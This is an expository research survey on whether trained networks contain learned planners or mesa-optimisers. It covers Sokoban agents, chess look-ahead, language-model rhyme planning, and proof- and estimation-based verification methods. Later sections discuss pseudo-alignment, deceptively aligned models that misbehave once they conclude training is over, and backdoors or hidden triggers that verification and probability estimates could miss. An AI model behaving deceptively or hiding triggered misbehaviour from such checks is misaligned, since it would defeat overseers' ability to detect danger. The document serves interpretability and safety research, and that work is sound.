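The levels in these studies have four boxes on a 10 by 10 board with walls around the edge. During training, the agent gains 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 points for every move, so faster solutions score higher.

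The network follows a design that Guez and others published in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. Convolution kernels, which are three-by-three blocks of weights, compute each square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before every move, then carries the channels over to the next move. It has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2.

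The training was model-free, meaning nobody gave the network a simulator of the game or a planning routine. The network received a picture of the board and chose a move, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase the reward. Training lasted two billion moves.

The trained agent behaves as if it needs time to plan. It often walks in circles at the start of a level before moving a box. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that showing the network the opening position ten times before its first move improves its solve rate by 4.7%. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might, so this behaviour doesn't settle whether the network plans.

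### Reading the plan before the agent moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own agent with the same architecture and looked for a plan inside it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's activations. For each square, a probe was trained to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

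Probes that read only the 32 numbers stored at one square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows. As the network ran, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once, and they changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers.

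A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They edited the activations to remove the short route from the plan and start the agent on the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the levels, depending on which layer they edited. In levels with a short and a long route for a box, it pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

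These results show that the agent has something like a plan and acts on it. They provide less evidence about how the network makes the plan. Bush and colleagues thought the process resembled a search from both ends at once, but they inferred this from pictures of the arrows.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another network with this architecture and found that they could do without probes, because individual channels already store the plan. A high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

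| Channels | Number | What a high value on a square usually indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will walk off this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined movement | 29 | A planned movement in one of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
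| Unexplained | 21 | Unknown |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 59 movement channels path channels. For example, in a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 8, the agent has to push right on squares 1 to 7. Kernels that read the picture start filling the channels by putting a high value on square 1, where the box stands, and on square 7, next to the target. One extension kernel then copies high values one square to the right, and another copies them one square to the left. After one round, squares 2 and 6 also have high values. Squares 3 and 5 follow in the second round, and square 4 joins the two ends in the third. The real values are less tidy, but the plan grows in the same way.

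Other kernels make a route turn by passing a value from, say, the "push right" channel to the "push down" channel. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when something blocks them.

Obstacles put negative values into the path channels, and the extension kernels spread these just as they spread positive values. In one level, a route growing backward from the target reached a fork, carried straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value at the second wall travelled back along the route and weakened it until the other branch of the fork replaced it. That branch met the route growing from the box, which completed the plan. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network produced a plan that ran through the wall.

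When a box has two good routes, the channels for different directions subtract from one another on the same square, so a slight lead for "down" over "right" grows until only "down" remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the kernels connecting those two channels, both routes stayed active.

This competition would cause trouble if the agent needed to push one box right across a square now and another box down across the same square later. The network avoids this by using separate long-term channels for moves more than about ten steps away. These channels do not take part in the competition, and they transfer the later move to a short-term channel once the earlier one is over.

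### How well the explanation holds up

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan by erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step. The network could still recompute each channel from the current picture, so it lost only its memory of the plan. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

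Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. This worked at least 98.9% of the time for the next-action channels, which is unsurprising because they sit just before the output. It worked 86.3% of the time for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Earlier probes had scored 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

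The account of backtracking has weaker support. On a sample from 512 levels, forcing negative values in the long-term channels to be positive stopped a plan from retreating in about 85% of cases, but doing the same in the short-term channels worked in only 49%. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as settling the competition between directions.

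They examined four more networks, each trained from a different random start, to check that their explanation did not apply to only one network. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each, and all four had similar extension kernels. Most also showed the expected competition between directions. Networks with this architecture therefore seem to learn much the same algorithm each time, at least in this game.

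Taufeeque and colleagues have not explained 21 of the channels, and they cannot say how the agent decides to leave one box half-way and work on another. Slightly changing an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the plan for no reason they can identify. Even the labelled channels don't match their labels exactly. A simple formula based on the board and the agent's later moves had a correlation of only 66% with the box-movement channels, although the researchers regard this as a lower bound.

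Such gaps matter little for showing that a network contains a planner, but they would matter much more for proving that it contains none, because the unexplained channels could contain one.

### What checking each kernel would have shown

A verifier that examined this network one kernel at a time could prove lemmas that don't refer to boxes, targets or the future. For an extension kernel, it could prove that a high value on one square raises the value on the square next to it, but a kernel that shifts a photograph by one pixel does the same arithmetic. For a kernel involved in the competition, it could prove that a high value in one channel lowers the value in another, but a network that classifies photographs might use the same operation to tell a cat from a dog.

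A channel represents "push right" only because of its connections. Some kernels write to it when they detect a box or a target, and others read from it to choose the agent's next move. In a channel that stored brightness, the same extension kernel would spread brightness across an image. Checking the kernel alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Repetition matters as much as connection because each application of a kernel extends a route by one square, so the network must apply its kernels many times to form a long plan. Over many steps, small differences in a kernel can have large effects. If each step multiplied a value by 0.9, about 12% of it would remain after 20 squares. If each step multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow to nearly seven times its original size. The two kernels would look almost identical to a verifier that checked only a single step, but only one of them could sustain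 a long plan.

Similarly, in the real network, the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer on boards much larger than those used in training. The network fails at zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of certain recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved levels of up to 25 by 25. With larger factors, the plan can get stuck in a loop while values elsewhere change chaotically.

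Checking a whole layer instead of a single kernel would help, because a layer contains many of the connections, but it would still miss the loop that feeds the third layer's output back to the first. The researchers understood the kernels only after comparing the channels with the agent's later moves to work out what the channels represented. They chose Sokoban partly because earlier studies had consistently found that this architecture plans in it. Someone verifying an unfamiliar network would not know which behaviour to compare the channels with.

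### What the network is trying to achieve

Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimiser must explicitly represent its objective. The Sokoban evidence is weakest on this point. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also act as a rough value function, an estimate of how good each action is. Positive values come from targets and negative values from obstacles, and the competition usually selects the direction with the higher value. In their slides, they more cautiously call this "sort of a value function".

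If the channels followed the training reward exactly, a longer route would have a lower value, because each move reduces the reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the channels. The agent normally takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the competition then suppresses the alternatives.

The researchers confirmed this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They filled in most of both routes for the network in advance. When they left two squares of each route unfinished, the agent took the longer route. When they left three squares of the longer route unfinished and two of the shorter one, it took the shorter route.

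This is a small, harmless case of what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. "Take the shortest route" and "take the route that connects first" usually select the same moves, and the difference appears only when someone interferes with the network. Checking the training reward would not have revealed it, and finding it from behaviour alone would have required an unusual game level.

The experiments leave much of the objective unclear. They don't show a single place where the network scores a complete plan, or how it ranks one box against another. Targets appear in the network's input as red squares, so "put boxes on targets" and "put boxes on red squares" are the same goal on every training level, much as reaching doors and reaching red things were for the maze agent. Telling such goals apart is a separate problem from finding the planner.

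Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The Sokoban network chooses by comparing a few numbers, like the distance program on the 16-square grid, but it computes those numbers afresh for each level. This makes it much closer to the search program, so calling it a mesa-optimiser seems fair. But a formal definition that required the network to list complete plans and score each one might exclude it. A verifier using that definition could then correctly report that the network contains no optimiser, even though it plans dozens of moves ahead.

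### Did anyone predict this?

Before anyone had worked out the Sokoban algorithm, a group of researchers argued on the Alignment Forum that people should stop looking for an "optimiser module" in trained networks. They compared networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts shaped by years of careful analysis and may skip most of the analysis. They expected learned optimisers to be a similar mixture of rules of thumb and fragments of search, with no clear boundary between the optimiser and the rest of the network.

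The prediction about modules held up well in the Sokoban network, which has no separate search module. Planning involves 59 of the network's 96 channels, spread over all three layers, and the same channels store the plan, extend it and help to choose between routes.

The prediction of a messy mixture was less accurate. The group called an algorithm "clean" if it applies the same simple step over and over, which is what the extension kernels do. The network also uses some rules of thumb, such as a preference for straight lines, but the core of its algorithm is clean. The Sokoban network is recurrent, however, while the group was writing about transformers and ordinary convolutional networks, which run each layer once. The group said its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

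They also expected networks to become optimisers gradually. The evidence is mixed. In the Sokoban network, the pattern of competition between directions emerged abruptly, within the first 19 million of two billion training steps (less than 1%), and then grew stronger without changing its form. The usefulness of planning seems to have grown more steadily. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million moves and found that it benefited more from extra thinking time as its plans became easier to read.

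Their predictions about transformers need evidence from other networks. Researchers have looked for planning in transformers that play chess and ones that write text.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an ordinary search algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes a position and outputs a move in a single pass. It has separate activations for each square of the board, which makes it easier to investigate where it stores information about a future move.

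The researchers selected 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle had one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and a second move by the first player. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the square where the player's second move would land had a large effect, equivalent at one layer to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the ordinary squares had, on average, less than a third of that effect in log-odds.

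One attention head seemed to carry information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only the weight between those two squares in that head to zero reduced the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe also predicted the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

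This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It's weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the work and reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position, roughly as the grandmaster analogy would suggest.

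A network can also contain look-ahead without following it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten puzzles" to find out whether look-ahead fails or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, proving what the look-ahead heads compute would not establish which move the network plays.

### Planning ahead in language models

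A language model writes one token at a time, but it does some tasks better if it prepares for a word that comes much later. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature here is a pattern of activation that stands for a particular concept.

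When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they injected a planned word of their own, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The same representation must also change the words in between, so that they lead up to it. For example, in the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" rather than "a".

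Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family of models. The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when the next word needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made successful models do worse on words that need "an", and amplifying them helped models that had failed. When writing rhymes, the larger models chose a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word, but the words in between did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

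Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more confident. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning universal. In one test, they deleted the last word of a generated line and asked the model to supply it again without the first line. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it.

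The disagreement is partly about where to look for a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families and found that probes could often predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, especially in larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, doing so about 63% of the time at the best layer. The others relied throughout on the last word of the first line. A model that uses "fright" when it generates the rhyming word may have no plan stored at the line break, even if a probe can predict "night" from the activations there.

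The experiments on Gemma-3-27B also show the risk of checking components separately. Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of attention heads at the line break and found that no single head had a measurable effect. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word also did almost nothing, but replacing the top five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time. Someone who tested the heads individually would have concluded that none mattered, although together they carried most of the information. The result comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

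These plans are also short. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) finds that in two models, signs of planning weaken sharply as the planned token gets further away. Hanna and Ameisen report that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their 14-billion-parameter model, and that a model uses different circuits for different planning tasks. This fits the earlier prediction that transformers would have many specialised mechanisms instead of one general optimiser. But the largest model in these tests had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are much more capable. The tests also covered only planning within a line or sentence, not what a model can do by writing out its reasoning.

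### Transformers that fit a model to their prompt

Some researchers use "mesa-optimiser" for something that involves no planning. A language model can often learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In 2023, von Oswald and others argued that transformers do this by solving a regression problem as they run. They called this mesa-optimisation because regression means minimising an error.

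A small example shows how attention could do this. Suppose the prompt gives two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks what goes with 3. One can fit a rule $y = wx$ by choosing $w$ to minimise the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$. The prediction for a new number $x$ is then

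$$wx = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x).$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, the prediction for 3 is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is correct. The formula adds up the earlier answers $y_i$, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. An attention head without the softmax step computes this kind of weighted sum, so one head can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and further layers can add more steps. A later architecture, MesaNet, builds this sort of fitting into its layers.

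A network that runs gradient descent on the numbers in its prompt can defensibly be called a mesa-optimiser, because gradient descent is itself an optimiser, but its objective is only to fit those numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this isn't agentic behaviour, and present the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimiser that does act in an environment. A specification that banned every kind of internal optimisation would exclude both networks. It could also rule out learning from examples in a prompt, which is one of the main reasons people find language models useful.

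## Proofs that start from an understanding of the network

Researchers identified the planner in the Sokoban network by working out what its channels do. The same kind of understanding might support a proof that another network has no planner. An engineer would identify the algorithm the network runs and check that this algorithm optimises nothing. A verifier would then prove that the network never departs from the algorithm by more than a stated error. This is the most direct way to rule out a mesa-optimiser, but whether it works depends on what the error covers.

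### What the error has to cover

Let $f$ be the network and $g$ the known algorithm, and suppose a verifier proves that

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in A.$$

This can rule out a specified harm. If $g$ never outputs more than 5 and only outputs above 8 are dangerous, then a $\delta$ of 2 proves that $f$ is safe on $A$. When the network scores several options and picks the highest, the proof establishes its choice only where $g$'s best option leads by more than $2\delta$. For example, if $g$ scores two options 4.0 and 3.5 and $\delta$ is 0.3, the network's own scores could be 3.7 and 3.8, so it might pick the second option.

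The inequality does not show that $f$ works in the same way as $g$. On the 16-square grid, the search program and the lookup table return identical moves, so $\delta$ is zero even though only the first one searches. To exclude search, the comparison has to extend to the network's intermediate results, in steps too small to contain a search. It has to hold for every input in $A$, since an average error can hide rare misbehaviour. It also has to account for the parts of the network that have no counterpart in $g$, because they might carry out the search.

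### Proving accuracy with and without understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much it helps to understand a network when proving something about it. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starts, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on that accuracy.

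The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 12, 40, 37, 9, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37, and the model outputs 40. The list 40, 39, 39, 39 is harder, because the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention.

The most obvious proof runs the model on every list. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on lists that mix them. For example, to prove that the model is right on 12, 40, 37, 9, it is enough to check lists such as 12, 40, 12, 9 and 37, 40, 37, 9, which contain the same largest number, the same last number and at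 most one other. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

Even shorter proofs treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each. This loses information about how the parts vary together, as the box did in the two-neuron example. Where two parts depended on the same number, Gross and colleagues lost less information by moving whatever depended only on that number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, one of their proofs guaranteed only half as much accuracy.

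| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check simpler lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also take worst cases separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without the correction | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| A cruder approximation of one part | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Without any understanding of the model, that means one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion numbers. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely.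 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means.

Understanding the network also made some proofs feasible that would otherwise have been impossible. For lists of 20 numbers, running the network on every list would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The proof based on simpler lists took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

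The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. If 100 unrelated errors are each either 0.01 or −0.01, they mostly cancel and add up to around 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about how they combine has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues had a worse version of this problem when they approximated several matrices in the attention head and multiplied the results. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

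These proofs are a real achievement, but they are far from ruling out an optimiser. An accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 787,000 lists on which the model could output anything. The theorem also concerns only accuracy, so a lookup table with the same outputs would satisfy it. Understanding the network shortens the proof but adds nothing about the mechanism to the conclusion. These models also find a maximum, as the tournament in the route planner did, so some people might call them optimisers even given a perfect account of how they work.

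### Circuits with proved error bounds

A more recent method proves that one part of a network, called a circuit, accounts for nearly all of its output. Researchers usually look for a circuit by fixing the rest of the network's activations at constant values and testing whether the output changes much on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead combine the full network and the isolated circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images.

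They tried this on four standard image tasks. Circuits found by sampling stayed within $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the task. The proved circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. On one task they averaged 19 convolution filters instead of 16. Finding a proved circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

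Fixing the activations outside the circuit at constants is somewhat artificial, because they vary in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also proved a guarantee that holds when those activations take any values the network produces on a region of inputs. Circuits found by the usual methods met this requirement in 33% to 63% of cases.

This is close to the inequality between $f$ and $g$, with the circuit as $g$. Anything outside the circuit, including a planner, can move the output by at most $\delta$ from what the circuit produces when the rest of the network is held constant. However, the guarantee holds only near the chosen images, and someone still has to work out what the circuit does.

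A toy example in the paper shows another limitation. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts that output

$$x_2, \quad x_1, \quad x_1, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad 0.$$

Here $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. Combining all six parts with $\oplus$ always gives $x_2$. The first part alone also gives $x_2$, and so do the second and fourth together. These two circuits have no parts in common, yet both match the whole network exactly. Similarly, a network could contain both a lookup table and a search routine that produce the same answers, so proving that the table accounts for the output would not show that the search routine is absent.

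### Checking an explanation step by step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out what an explanation must get right inside a network as well as at its output. They divide the network into steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the explanation into matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into human-readable symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations.

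Write $T_i(x)$ for the network's state after its first $i$ steps on input $x$. One requirement tests each step of the explanation separately:

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

At each step, the explanation starts from the network's real previous state, so earlier mistakes cannot build up. Another requirement runs the explanation from the beginning:

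$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = (h_i \circ \cdots \circ h_1)(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The researchers also require that the network's final answer rarely changes when they translate the explanation's result back into activations and put these into the network. They check this for single steps and for all the steps up to a given point.

Success on single steps does not guarantee success when the steps run together. If each of $n$ steps fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the whole chain could fail on up to a fraction $n\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1% each, that limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier explanation of a network that does modular addition came with evidence about the separate components but not about their combination.

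Their main test case was a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. These are logic puzzles like those in the verification competition, but each condition has only two parts. Each puzzle has ten conditions on up to five variables, and the network decides whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. It was right 99.76% of the time.

The first block of the network reads the puzzle and stores its conditions. The second block has 512 hidden neurons, but only 34 noticeably affect the answer. Each of these responds to puzzles that particular assignments would solve, and strong activity in any one of them makes the network answer that a solution exists. Five variables give 32 possible assignments, and together the 34 neurons test all of them.

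The algorithm that Palumbo and colleagues found is an exhaustive search. It reports whether a solution exists but does not act on one, which makes it a borderline case under the 2019 definition of an optimiser. It is still a good example of what understanding a network can achieve, because testing only the network's answers would not have distinguished this method from a cleverer one.

The explanation passed some checks much more convincingly than others:

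| Check | Upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Conditions stored by the first block match the explanation | 0.004% |
| Replacing the first block with its explanation changes the answer | 4.2% |
| Detailed rules fail to predict which of the 34 neurons are active | 18.2% |
| Simpler rules fail to predict which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% |
| Explanation with detailed rules gives a different final answer | 1.28% |
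| Explanation with simpler rules gives a different final answer | 0.29% |

The simpler rules predict the neurons less accurately but the answer more accurately. An explanation can therefore match a network's outputs almost perfectly while describing poorly how the network produces them. Ruling out an optimiser depends on how well the explanation describes the internals.

All the figures in the table come from statistical tests. The first is based on no failures in 80,000 puzzles, but the tests would probably have missed a behaviour that occurs on one puzzle in a million. Palumbo and colleagues also used an automated solver to check whether the rules they had assigned to the neurons could decide every 2-SAT problem correctly, but a proof about those rules does not carry over to the network.

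The result can also depend on which differences the researchers choose to ignore. When Palumbo and colleagues applied their tests to the modular addition network, they first treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. The explanation then matched perfectly. When they instead rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, the bound on the error rate for one component rose to 100%. The first choice is reasonable for explaining how the network adds, but it ignores variation that doesn't affect addition, and that variation could carry information for some other purpose.

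### Giving up strict proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that no pattern exists is often extremely hard. For example, mathematicians expect that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

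ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, which treats things as unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate of one tenth for the chance that a given digit has a particular value, and the estimate would change if someone later found a pattern in the digits. For the models that find the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation whose accuracy estimates were much closer to the truth than the proved bounds.

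Without a proof, there has to be some other way to judge whether an explanation is good. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds the information needed to state the explanation to the surprise that remains once it is known, both measured in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of them. If "true" and "false" were equally likely for each combination, the total surprise would be 256 bits, the same as for 256 fair coin tosses all landing heads.

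The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this fact takes one bit and makes the behaviour much less surprising:

$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

Describing a pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and helps only a little, bringing the total to 107.17 bits. But every AND gate in the top half of the circuit also matches an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Describing this match takes 7 more bits and shows that the two halves always give opposite outputs, so one of them must be true. The total falls to 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

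The best explanation here is also a proof, although ARC does not expect this in general. If a network has only memorised unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table. Hypotheses about search could be compared by the surprise they leave. If an explanation without search leaves a great deal of surprise, and one with search leaves little, that is good evidence for search. If an explanation without search leaves little surprise, that is weaker evidence that search is absent, because someone might still find a better explanation. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

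### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025 the organisation adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* asks for a method that estimates a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, using about the same amount of computation. The method, $G$, receives the network's weights, an explanation of its structure, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Sampling would use $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M$, so the estimate has to satisfy

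$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big].$$

The input has two parts, $c$ and $x$. The method must estimate the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, so the explanation cannot simply contain the answer.

ARC also requires the method to be "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, but the only available argument about its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and still estimate an average of 0 for the rest, until an explanation justified a different estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

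The explanation need not make sense to people. It could be as large and as hard to read as the network. ARC hopes a second algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

The intended use is to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability that all three hold is then $10^{-18}$, whereas sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one example.

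The latest results concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it. The description includes averages, variances and correlations, and can include more complicated relations between neurons, which takes more computation. The approach resembles the assume-guarantee method, but each layer passes on an estimated distribution instead of a proved range.

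The two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers, which outputs $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, shows the advantage of this approach. If $x$ follows a standard bell curve, each neuron has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, so the network's average output is about 0.798. A formula gives this immediately, while an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

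For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. Their typical relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling that many inputs would have only about a 1% chance of finding such an event.

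This is encouraging for a method meant to detect rare behaviour, but the theoretical guarantee holds only on average over random weights. Trained networks remain an open problem, as do networks designed to defeat the method. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because its weights were no longer random.

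### Where estimates could miss rare behaviour

A mistaken assumption of independence does the most damage when misbehaviour is very rare, as it might be in a deceptively aligned model. If the three conditions each have a probability of one in a million, assuming independence gives an estimate of one in 10^18 that all three hold. But if the model's output meets all three whenever the model concludes that training is over, the conditions have a common cause and hold together. The true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation that overlooked the common cause would falsely reassure people about the behaviour they wanted to detect.

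ARC's accuracy requirement allows such mistakes. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, which corresponds to a million samples, and a catastrophe has probability $10^{-12}$. The inequality allows a typical error of about $10^{-9}$, a thousand times the probability being estimated, so a method that always answered zero would pass. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. This is a hope about future research that the inequality does not guarantee.

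The explanation is another source of error because ARC does not require the method to check it. An unusual fact about a network may have no short proof, so the method may have to rely on the output of the algorithm that tracked training without checking it. ARC proposes to address hidden triggers through this algorithm, which would record structure, including any backdoor, as training creates it. The idea is sensible, but ARC had made only partial progress even on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

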